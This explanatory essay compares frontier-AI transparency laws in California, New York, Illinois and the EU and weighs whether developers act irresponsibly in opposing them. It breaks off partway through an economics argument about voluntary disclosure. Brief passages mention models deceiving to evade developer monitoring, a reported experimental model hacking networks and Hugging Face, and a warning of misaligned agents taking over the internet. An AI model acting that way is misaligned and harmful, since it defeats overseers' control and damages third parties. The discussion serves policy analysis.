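# Is It Irresponsible for AI Developers to Oppose Transparency Rules? The Argument and the Industry's Positions

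## What transparency rules and guardrails require of AI developers

Transparency rules for AI developers are laws that require the companies building the most capable AI systems to disclose how they manage severe risks, what their tests of each new model found, and when something has gone badly wrong. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have all adopted such rules since 2024. Some developers, investors and trade groups fought them, others supported them, and by late 2026 several former opponents were asking for stricter ones. Critics call the opposition irresponsible because, they argue, a company that builds something with catastrophic potential should not resist a duty to explain how it controls the danger. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker made a similar charge when he signed his state's law in July 2026, blaming federal inaction on "special interests that profit from the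 industry having no regulation," the Daily Herald reported. Opponents answer that the rules are expensive and time-consuming, expose secrets, and entrench the largest firms, and that Congress rather than the states should set them. The strength of each side's case depends on what each law requires, and those requirements vary considerably.

### Five rungs of obligation

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains one. The duties a law can place on such a company form a ladder, from the lightest to the heaviest:

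1. Publish a safety framework, a standing document that describes how the company tests for severe risks and what it does when it finds them.
2. Publish a transparency report with each new model, covering its tests, risks and safeguards. Companies usually call this a system card or model card.
3. Report serious incidents to a government within a fixed time.
4. Submit to an independent audit, in which an outside body checks whether the developer did what it said or what the law requires.
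5. Accept that a government may block a release or pull a model from the market.

The first three are transparency rules, which require a developer to disclose information but let it decide whether to release a model. Audits and blocking powers are guardrails, meaning binding limits on what the developer may do. The two groups overlap somewhat, since an audit also produces information and a published framework can bind the company that wrote it. The distinction still matters because transparency rules alone allow a company to release a model it has described as dangerous, as long as its own framework permits the release and its reports are honest.

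### California's SB 53

California enacted Senate Bill 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. Secondary accounts disagree on some details, including the maximum fine. The statute's text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), settles these disagreements.

The act covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by dividing the work into stages. Most of the duties apply only to a "large frontier developer," one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. A startup with modest revenue that crosses the computing threshold must file a basic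 model report and incident reports, but not a framework, and the act sets no civil penalty for failing to file the reports.

A fixed computing threshold can become a less accurate way to identify frontier models as training methods change. The California Department of Technology must therefore recommend to the Legislature, by January 1, 2027 and every year after, whether to update the definitions.

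Most of the act's duties depend on one term, catastrophic risk. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
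- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition leaves out information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form, lawful federal government activity, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. A fall in a company's share value does not count as property damage. The thresholds are high enough to exclude an autonomous cyberattack that did $900 million of damage and hurt nobody, as well as deepfakes, biased hiring software, and most harms that affect people one at a time.

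A large frontier developer must write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten subjects, including the thresholds at which the company judges a capability dangerous, the mitigations it then applies, its use of outside assessors, and the security of unreleased model weights (the numerical parameters that make up a trained model). It must also address the risks of using a model inside the company, including the risk that the model gets around human oversight. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

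The act leaves each company to set its own danger threshold and minimum safeguards, and the state can then penalize the company for breaking its own rules. This gives published promises some legal force, which they lacked when frameworks were voluntary. It also gives a company's lawyers a reason to prefer loose wording, because a promise to "consider further safeguards" is much harder to break than a promise to withhold a model.

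Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must include the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. A system card that contains this information meets the requirement.

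"Deploy" here means making a model available to third parties, so a company that keeps a powerful model for its own use does not have to publish a report on it. A large developer must still send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

**Incident reports.** The act recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

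- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

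Under this wording, only deception by a model can trigger a report before anyone is harmed. If a foreign intelligence service copied a company's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not be reportable.

A frontier developer must report an incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, within 24 hours. The act exempts these reports from California's public records law, so the public does not get to read them. Starting on January 1, 2027, the office will send the Legislature and the governor an annual report with anonymized, aggregated information. The state attorney general and the office may also pass individual reports to other state agencies or the federal government.

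**Redactions and false statements.** Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The act also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers from making such statements about their compliance with their own frameworks. A statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time is not a violation.

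**Whistleblowers.** A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the act or about a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. It also may not use a contract to prevent the disclosure. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the information shows such a violation or danger. Large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter, except that an executive accused in a report does not receive it.

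Once an employee shows in court that the disclosure probably contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. An employee who wins can recover attorney's fees. But SB 53 defines "covered employee" narrowly, as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who happens to discover a problem would probably not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, traced the narrow scope to late amendments. SB 53 leaves intact whatever protection California's general whistleblower statute gives other employees.

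SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity, and has no higher tier for repeat violations. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, and it applies only to large frontier developers. For a company just over the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. It is a far smaller share for the leading developers, so any deterrent effect has to come mostly from publicity and the prospect of several violations at once.

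### What a developer files, step by step

Suppose a company with $3 billion in annual revenue trains a model above the computing threshold in early 2026. Its published framework includes a biological threshold. If a model can give a novice expert-level help in producing a dangerous pathogen, the company will add specified safeguards before releasing it.

In April, testers find that the model crosses this threshold. The company does not have to report this to the state as an incident, because a dangerous capability discovered in testing is not a critical safety incident. It must still follow its framework by putting the promised safeguards in place. If it has been using the model internally and has assessed the catastrophic risk of doing so, it sends a summary of that assessment to the Office of Emergency Services in its next quarterly submission.

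The company releases the model on June 1. By that day it must have a transparency report on its website that gives the basic product facts and summarizes the biological assessment, its result, the role of any outside evaluators and the steps taken under the framework. It may remove details that would help someone make the pathogen if it explains the redaction and keeps the full text until at least 2031. No official has to approve the report or the release. If the company skipped the safeguards it promised, it has violated the act, and if it claims in the report that they are in place, it has probably also violated the ban on false statements.

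On October 1, the company discovers that someone used the model's expert-level help to make and release a pathogen, and that 60 people are seriously ill. This counts as harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. If more of the pathogen may still be circulating, the company must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours, by October 2. By October 16, it must file a report with the Office of Emergency Services that gives the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. The company can amend the report as it learns more. If it then tightens its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change. If it releases a substantially modified model, it needs a new transparency report.

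Under SB 53, California receives information and can seek a fine if the company withheld it, lied or broke its own rules. The state does not gain the power to take the model off the market at any point in this sequence.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois copied most of California's text, including the computing and revenue thresholds and the definition of catastrophic risk. The European Union's rules follow a different design. The table shows the main differences.

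| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties apply from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; enforceable from August 2, 2026 |
| Usual incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice |
| Outside checking | No mandatory audit | No mandatory audit | Annual independent audit | Commission may request access to evaluate a model |
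| Power to stop or withdraw a model on safety grounds | None | None | None | Commission may seek restriction, withdrawal or recall |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of global annual turnover |

**New York.** On March 27, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the amendment that finalized the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The amendment brought the law much closer to California's. It replaced a definition of large developers based on computing power with the $500 million revenue test and cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to the present figures, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

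The provisions that remain distinctive in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) are mostly administrative. Developers must report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe that it has, whichever comes first. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office can write regulations and may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so developers' duties in New York could grow without a new statute. The amended act contains no whistleblower protections of its own.

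New York also requires large frontier developers to register before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. They must file a disclosure statement that identifies their owners and contacts, renew it every two years, and pay their share of the office's costs. The requirement resembles a license, but the act gives the office no ground for refusing a statement because a model is dangerous, and the penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid assessments.

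Illinois Senate Bill 315 is the first US law to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Under the bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer must hire a competent third-party auditor every year, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies as large. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets to see unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on its own premises without taking notes. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

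The auditor checks whether the company complies with the act's framework and disclosure requirements and examines its internal controls. The auditor does not certify that a model is safe, and a developer with an undemanding framework could pass. The audit requirement is still a real step beyond California's law, under which nobody outside the company has to compare its framework with its conduct unless the attorney general investigates. Suitable auditors may be hard to find. Latham & Watkins warns that traditional auditors may lack the technical expertise, while AI safety researchers may lack audit experience or sufficient independence.

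Illinois has whistleblower protections similar to California's and a registration requirement similar to New York's, with annual renewal. Incident reports go to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. If the company in the example above had discovered its incident at noon on March 1, 2027, it would have had until noon on March 4 to report it in New York and Illinois, and until March 16 in California.

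All three states let their officials designate a federal standard for incident reporting that developers can follow instead of the state's. Illinois sets the strictest condition because the federal regime must also include independent audits, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains.

**The European Union.** The AI Act applies to every provider of a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, regardless of revenue, and adds duties for the most advanced models. As adopted in 2024, it presumes that a model is in this advanced group if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. All providers must document their models for authorities or for companies that build on them, adopt a copyright policy, and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and mitigate "systemic risks."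 These include weapons, cyber offense and loss of control, which the American laws also cover, as well as harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

Europe's duty to mitigate is substantive because a regulator, the Commission's AI Office, can judge whether a company's mitigation is adequate. California instead requires companies to describe their approach to mitigation and follow it. Much of the European disclosure goes to the AI Office, and the public sees less of it.

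A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives providers a detailed way to meet these duties. Signing is voluntary, and most relevant providers have signed, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The deadline for a first report depends on the harm: two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health or property. Theft of model weights counts as a cybersecurity breach, so the code covers the quiet theft that California's definition leaves out.

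The AI Office can request information and access to a model, require specific mitigations, and ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. This puts the EU on the highest rung, although developers do not need approval before they release a model. The maximum fine is also much larger. At three percent of turnover, it would be $90 million for the $3 billion company in the example. The Commission says it will use technical talks with providers first and keep its formal powers in reserve. The office may lack the capacity to use those powers. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

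European officials also use the phrase "transparency rules" for the requirements, in effect since August 2026, that chatbots identify themselves as AI and deepfakes carry labels. These help users recognize AI and AI-generated content, but have little to do with how developers handle severe risks.

### What is in force in December 2026

Two of the four regimes now bind developers. California's has applied since January 1, 2026. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2, 2025 to models placed on the market from that date, and the AI Office has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. The EU's recent AI Omnibus package postponed the main requirements for high-risk AI systems but did not change these dates, as WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) confirms.

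All of New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois's act takes effect the same day, including its requirements for registration, model reports and incident reports, but it defers the framework and audit requirements to 2028. The first audit reports are unlikely to appear before then.

California may go further. In September 2026, two years after vetoing a tougher bill, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). On November 18, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) set out next steps toward mandatory safety standards and oversight. Newsom has also signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent third-party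 assessments of AI risks (Manteca Bulletin, *Newsom signs McNerney’s bill to assess potential AI safety risks*).

No federal statute imposes any of the five obligations on frontier developers. President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a government review of new frontier models, but Latham & Watkins describe the review as voluntary. In September 2026, Senate negotiators were working on a draft bill that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026).

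## The argument that opposing these rules is irresponsible

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay on AI risk, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the frontier developer Anthropic, wrote that "it's the least responsible players who advocate most strongly against regulation." He was discussing AI systems that escape human control, and in that passage he named no company and gave no evidence for the pattern. Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that lobbying against rules is itself irresponsible. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reported a more cautious statement from an August exchange with the investor Gavin Baker, in which Amodei wrote that whether regulation serves ordinary people "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of."

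Amodei has an interest in making this charge because Anthropic had supported the California and New York laws, so its rivals look worse by comparison. Olson (2026) reported in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that Anthropic was expected to soon seek $100 billion in a stock offering at a $2 trillion valuation. White House AI advisor David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley argue that a slowdown brokered by the leading developers could lock in their lead. Amodei may still be right, but his statement is not independent evidence for the charge.

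In late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned in an open letter that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that sells no AI models but campaigns for stricter regulation, responded with *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter*. In it, J.B. Branch, who directs the group's federal AI work, said the same companies were spending millions on lobbyists to weaken or block guardrails. Branch called the hypocrisy "equal parts staggering and disgusting" and argued that a threat serious enough to demand government action also demands binding rules. The statement treats the signers as one group, although Anthropic had backed all three state laws.

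Some of the critics have worked at the companies. In *Letter from OpenAI Whistleblowers*, Saunders and Kokotajlo (2024) criticized OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, the tougher California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed that year. They called the company's complaints "not constructive" and doubted its good faith. They wrote that Anthropic, by contrast, had raised specific concerns, asked for changes, and then concluded that the bill was probably beneficial. Both men had resigned because they lost trust in OpenAI, and they said it had threatened their equity to keep them from criticizing it. An OpenAI spokesperson told Business Insider that they had mischaracterized its position.

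By July 2026, seven current OpenAI employees had also given more than $215,000 to a super PAC (a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums) that favors tighter rules, according to Fearn (2026) in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President*.

Lawmakers and bill sponsors make related criticisms. Fortune's *A 3-person policy non-profit that worked on California’s AI safety law* (2025) reported that Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, accused OpenAI of trying to weaken the bill. In September 2026, the sponsors of the California, New York and Illinois laws told developers that they had a "moral responsibility to take extraordinary action" on safety (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, 2026). The sponsors were asking for a jointly negotiated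 slowdown, so their statement supports the idea of a special duty but doesn't say that lobbying violates it. They also have their own laws to defend, and Alex Bores had just narrowly lost a congressional primary in which an industry-backed network spent about $8.2 million against him.

### The argument in six steps

These critics mostly assert the conclusion. Assembled from their statements, the reasoning behind it runs as follows:

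1. Developers themselves say that the risks of frontier models are grave.
2. They hold information about those risks that outsiders need.
3. They do not reliably release it unless someone makes them.
4. A transparency rule would bring it out.
5. The rule would do so at modest cost.
6. A developer that opposes the rule without offering a better alternative therefore fails in its duty of care toward the people its models could harm.

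The leading developers have said that AI poses grave risks. In 2025 OpenAI warned that one of its models outperformed 94 percent of expert virologists on a virology test, San Francisco Public Press reported. In September 2026 Amodei worried in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. That month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX all endorsed a potential pause in development. Critics can hold each company to its own admissions, but to show that an investor or developer who has always doubted the danger is acting irresponsibly, they need evidence of the danger itself. Amodei concedes in his January essay that there is some chance the skeptics are right.

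Developers have private information about their models because they run the tests and watch the models in use, often before anyone outside has access. Saunders and Kokotajlo point out that if a company does something seriously unsafe, its employees will know first. In July 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into several computer networks and spent days hacking Hugging Face, another AI company. A coalition of 15 states then demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026).

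However, developers may know less than this premise suggests. San Francisco Public Press quotes Amodei's admission that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work." Even if a law makes a company publish its test results, the company can't disclose an understanding it doesn't have.

**Unreliable disclosure.** Some companies already publish system cards that run to hundreds of pages, a record the next section examines, so the claim here is only that voluntary disclosure is unreliable. In theory, competition discourages disclosure. Amodei describes a parallel case in his January essay, where he writes that the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons account for close to 5 percent of the cost of running some models. A rival can save money by leaving such filters out. Similarly, a company that publishes a bad test result suffers embarrassment that a silent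 competitor avoids. Public Citizen's *AI Cybersecurity Incidents Show Self-Regulation Can't Work* draws the same lesson from the Hugging Face hack.

The expert report that Newsom commissioned on AI policy cited tobacco and energy companies that misrepresented what they knew about their products. The report stated explicitly that it was not accusing AI companies of the same conduct.

Whether a transparency law makes information public depends on how it is written. Under SB 53, for example, the public does not see individual incident reports.

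Encode AI argued that SB 53 would codify commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made voluntarily. If so, a company that keeps its promises has little extra to do. But this is in tension with the claim that disclosure is unreliable, because the more the companies already publish, the less extra work a rule requires and the less it adds.

The argument can still hold despite this tension if companies differ in how much they disclose, or if their practices might change. A rule would then cost little for developers that already disclose, and would mainly affect those that don't or that plan to stop. The size of the gap between the best and worst disclosers therefore matters. The later section on cost also considers expenses that the voluntary commitments never involved, such as regulatory filings.

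The last step, that opposing these rules is a failure of care, is the most contestable. A duty of care normally governs how a company designs, tests and sells a product. To extend it to lobbying, critics must also hold that blocking a protection counts as exposing people to harm. That is plausible as a moral claim, even if no court would treat the lobbying as negligence. The phrase "without a better alternative" also needs to be read strictly, because a federal standard that nobody has drafted, or that has no realistic chance of passing, protects no one in the meantime.

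### How much carries over to audits and blocking powers

Much of the argument changes when the proposed law goes beyond disclosure.

| Step in the argument | Independent audit | Power to block a release |
|---|---|---|
| Developers call the risks grave | Carries over | Carries over, but officials need specific risks to test for |
| Developers hold needed information | Carries over | Carries over, but also casts doubt on officials' ability to judge |
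| Developers do not reliably release it | Critics must also show that published accounts need outside checking | Critics must also show that developers would release models that are too dangerous |
| The rule would work | Requires competent and independent auditors | Requires tests that can tell acceptable models from unacceptable ones |
| The cost is modest | Requires evidence on fees, staff time and security | Requires evidence on delay and on safe models wrongly blocked |

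Disputes over auditors' independence have already begun. Olson reports that Anthropic has pointed to the evaluation group METR as a possible third-party evaluator, but that skeptics object to financial and personal ties between the two organizations. A blocking power also raises worries about political favoritism, which hardly arise when a company only has to publish a document.

Amodei's own position has changed along these lines. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he explained that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic saw a high risk that early legislation would create pointless requirements and miss the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported disclosure, which could supply the evidence for more precise laws later. By June 2026 he wanted mandatory outside testing for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, with a government power to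 block models that pose unacceptable risks. He mainly cited the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model.

By this reasoning, a company could responsibly have opposed a blocking power in 2024 but would need much better reasons to oppose one now. Amodei's date for the turning point is also the date his own company changed its policy, and others may date it differently.

### Standards for judging a company's lobbying

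The economist Milton Friedman held that "the social responsibility of business is to increase its profits," a line that opens *The Corporation's Place in Society* (Rauterberg 2016), a review of a rival theory. Friedman added that a company must stay within the rules of the game, competing openly and without deception or fraud. By this standard, a developer may oppose a law because the law would cost it money, as long as it does so honestly and legally. But lobbying changes the rules, and if companies can shape them to suit themselves, a duty to stay within them restrains very little.

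The philosopher Joseph Heath sets out the rival theory in *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* (2014). He argues that societies let companies pursue profit because competitive markets tend toward Pareto efficiency, a state in which nobody can become better off without making someone else worse off. But markets do this only when certain conditions hold, such as companies bearing the costs they impose on others and buyers knowing what they are getting. When those conditions fail, profit loses its justification. Heath concludes that companies should not exploit market failures or oppose regulation aimed at correcting them. He compares this to sportsmanship, since a good competitor tries hard to win but does not cheat or game the rules.

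Frontier AI fits the theory fairly well. Much of the damage from a catastrophe would fall on people who never bought anything from the developer, and the developer knows things about its models that customers and the public do not. A transparency rule addresses this gap in knowledge directly and the uncompensated damage indirectly. Under Heath's standard, a developer that lobbies against a sound rule to protect its profits acts wrongly even if everything it says is true.

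Heath's list of duties also includes not erecting barriers to entry, a duty that applies to companies that support regulation too. In August 2026 OpenAI asked California to add requirements to SB 53. An expert told Fortune (2026) that the request might partly be meant to prevent a catastrophe and might also hinder competitors. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) noted that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers and security teams to handle a complex certification process, while startups would struggle. Amodei responds that Anthropic tries to design proposals that disadvantage frontier companies. The state laws' exemptions for smaller companies give his response some support.

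Philosophers have challenged Heath's approach. Endörfer and Larue, in *What's the Point of Efficiency?*, argue that it permits significant harms even in a perfectly competitive market, and that in real markets it demands either too much or too little. *Moving Beyond Market Failure* argues that some of the failures on Heath's list, such as companies' pursuit of special favors from the state, are really failures of government. This matters because a bill aimed at a real problem can still make things worse. Taken literally, a ban on opposing regulation "aimed at" market failures would stop a company from opposing a bill even if it had found a serious drafting error. A more workable version would forbid only opposition that serves to preserve profits from the failure, though outsiders can rarely be sure of a company's motives.

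Published lobbying standards rely less on motive. Under the OECD's voluntary, government-endorsed guidelines, multinational companies should not seek special exemptions from health, safety and environmental rules, and should lobby with transparency and integrity. Under the Global Standard on Responsible Climate Lobbying, which a group of investors launched in 2022, companies should disclose what they and their trade associations lobby for and correct any conflict with their stated climate goals. This consistency test would be easy to apply to AI. A developer would fail it by telling the public that its models could soon be catastrophic while telling legislators that the same danger was speculative.

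### The Hand formula

Negligence law offers a way to say when a precaution is worth its cost. In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), Judge Learned Hand considered a barge that had broken loose in New York Harbor with no attendant aboard. He reasoned that an owner owes a precaution when its burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L

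A precaution rarely removes the whole risk, so for a transparency rule the relevant figure is the amount by which the rule reduces P. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a rule costs $20 million a year in total and that the catastrophe it targets would cause a loss of $10 billion. The rule is then worth its cost if it lowers the annual chance of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points. The answer changes quickly with the assumptions:

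| Annual chance without the rule (invented) | Share of the risk the rule removes (invented) | Expected loss avoided per year | Worth $20 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | $50 million | Yes |
| 1% | 50% | $50 million | Yes |
| 1% | 10% | $10 million | No |
| 0.01% | 50% | $0.5 million | No |

Two well-informed people can therefore apply the formula correctly and disagree about whether a developer should accept the rule. Insurers can count past house fires, but nobody has a long record of AI catastrophes, so estimates of P depend on laboratory tests, extrapolation and guesses about what malicious people will do. In his January essay, Amodei says that by mid-2025 models might have been doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several areas relevant to biological weapons. He also acknowledges that many would-be attackers may lack the patience for a process that takes months.

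The share of the risk that a transparency rule removes is even harder to estimate. Publishing a test result reduces risk only if someone acts on it. A regulator might investigate, a researcher might find a flaw in the test, or the company might fix a problem to avoid having to disclose it. L is also debatable, because estimating it requires putting a value on lives. If L were $1 trillion instead of $10 billion, the last row would show $50 million in avoided losses and the answer would become yes.

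Whether a rule's benefit exceeds its cost doesn't depend on how much a developer's lobbying affects the bill's chance of passing. A developer might object that its effect is small, but that only makes the expected harm smaller. If its opposition lowers the chance of passage by 10 percentage points, the expected saving is a tenth of the rule's cost and the expected loss is a tenth of its benefit.

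The formula treats P as a known number, so it leaves out one benefit of disclosure. Much of Amodei's original case for transparency laws was that they would help people find out how large the risks are. That information has value even if the risks turn out to be small, because it could prevent unnecessary regulation later. A power to block releases offers much less of this benefit.

### Four kinds of opposition

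"Opposition" covers conduct that these standards treat very differently. The four companies below are invented.

**Rejecting one bill and offering an alternative.** Alder opposes a state bill because it requires a test that no laboratory can yet perform. Alder sends legislators a draft that removes the test but keeps the disclosure and incident-reporting duties. Proposing this draft easily meets Friedman's standard, and it meets Heath's if the draft corrects the same market failure as the bill. Under the Hand formula, Alder's draft could be the better precaution because it lowers the burden of compliance (B) while giving up little protection.

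The position would be weaker if Alder only praised alternatives in general terms and never worked to pass one. Critics have accused OpenAI of something similar. OpenAI (2024) said it supported federal regulation in its letter opposing SB 1047, and OpenAI (2025) asked California to harmonize its rules with national and global standards. Saunders and Kokotajlo called the federal efforts that OpenAI cited in 2024 "woefully inadequate."

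**Rejecting all binding rules.** Birch openly opposes every proposal, at every level of government. If it has always argued that catastrophic AI risks are remote, its opposition is acceptable under Friedman's standard, and under the Hand formula it is responsible only if Birch is right about P. The opposition is harder to defend under Heath's standard, because it would leave any real market failure uncorrected. The charge of irresponsibility is much stronger if Birch's own chief executive warns that its models may soon help people build weapons, because Birch then accepts that the risks are grave but refuses every binding response to them.

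Cedar tells a committee that a bill would force ten-person startups to hire auditors, although it knows that the bill exempts companies with less than $500 million in revenue. This lie fails even Friedman's standard, and it would be wrong even if the bill were terrible. By contrast, a company that sincerely predicts that developers will leave California is at worst mistaken, though Saunders and Kokotajlo dismissed such fears as "contrived." SB 53's ban on false statements probably wouldn't apply to Cedar's claim, because it covers statements about catastrophic risk and compliance with safety frameworks.

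Dogwood secretly pays for advertisements by a group that calls itself a coalition of small software companies. Every sentence in the advertisements may be accurate, but legislators and voters also need to know that a frontier developer is paying for the message. Dogwood violates the published lobbying standards, and Friedman's as well if concealment counts as deception.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have given $25 million to Leading the Future, a political network. Critics accuse the network of seeking to keep AI unregulated, while it describes itself as favoring federal rules. The donations appear in public filings, so the disagreement is about whose position the money represents. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* states that employees who donate speak for themselves. Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*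 disputes the company's account of its distance from the network.

### The case for telling lawmakers that a bill is bad

Developers and their defenders can reply that a company has a right, and perhaps a duty, to speak up about a harmful bill. The premise that developers hold information outsiders need supports this reply. The Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI* reports that Meta told California legislators no benchmarks existed for the safety testing described in Wiener's earlier bill. If that was true, legislators needed to hear it before they voted, whatever Meta's motives.

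Some of the strongest supporters of regulation accept the point. Amodei warned in January that overly prescriptive laws could become "safety theater" that wastes time without making anyone safer. An article in Lawfare urged legislators to be as humble as he is about a technology nobody fully understands. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, said opposition is healthy for a democracy because it shows a bill is "actually doing something," as Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) reported.

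The leak of Anthropic's own AI bill provoked a backlash in October 2026, according to Gold (2026) in *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash*. If opposing a safety bill were irresponsible in itself, everyone who criticized Anthropic's bill would have acted irresponsibly, whatever the bill contained.

The reply justifies honest criticism of a bill's contents, but not false claims or hidden funding, which deprive legislators of the information that makes industry testimony worth hearing. A company that relies on this reply should be able to name the provision that would fail, explain why, and say what version it would accept. By Saunders and Kokotajlo's account, Anthropic came fairly close to this on SB 1047, though they disagreed with some of the changes it requested. A company that asks for enough amendments can also weaken a bill without opposing it.

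## What developers disclose when no law requires it

The charge of irresponsibility assumes that developers do not reliably reveal what they know about their models unless required to. But Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) and a separate paper by the economist Sanford Grossman the same year showed that skeptical buyers can force almost every seller to reveal the quality of its product. If that held for frontier AI, a transparency rule would add very little.

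### The unraveling argument

Milgrom modeled a salesman who knows several facts about a product and wants a buyer to purchase more of it. The salesman may withhold facts but cannot misstate them. Communication costs nothing, and the buyer can tell when the salesman is withholding something. Under these conditions, the buyer does best to assume that any missing fact is very unfavorable, so the salesman does best to disclose everything. Economists call this unraveling, because one group of sellers after another stops benefiting from silence.

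Suppose many AI developers have models with safety scores spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can prove it for free. Customers know the spread but not the individual scores, and they pay more for a model they believe is safer.

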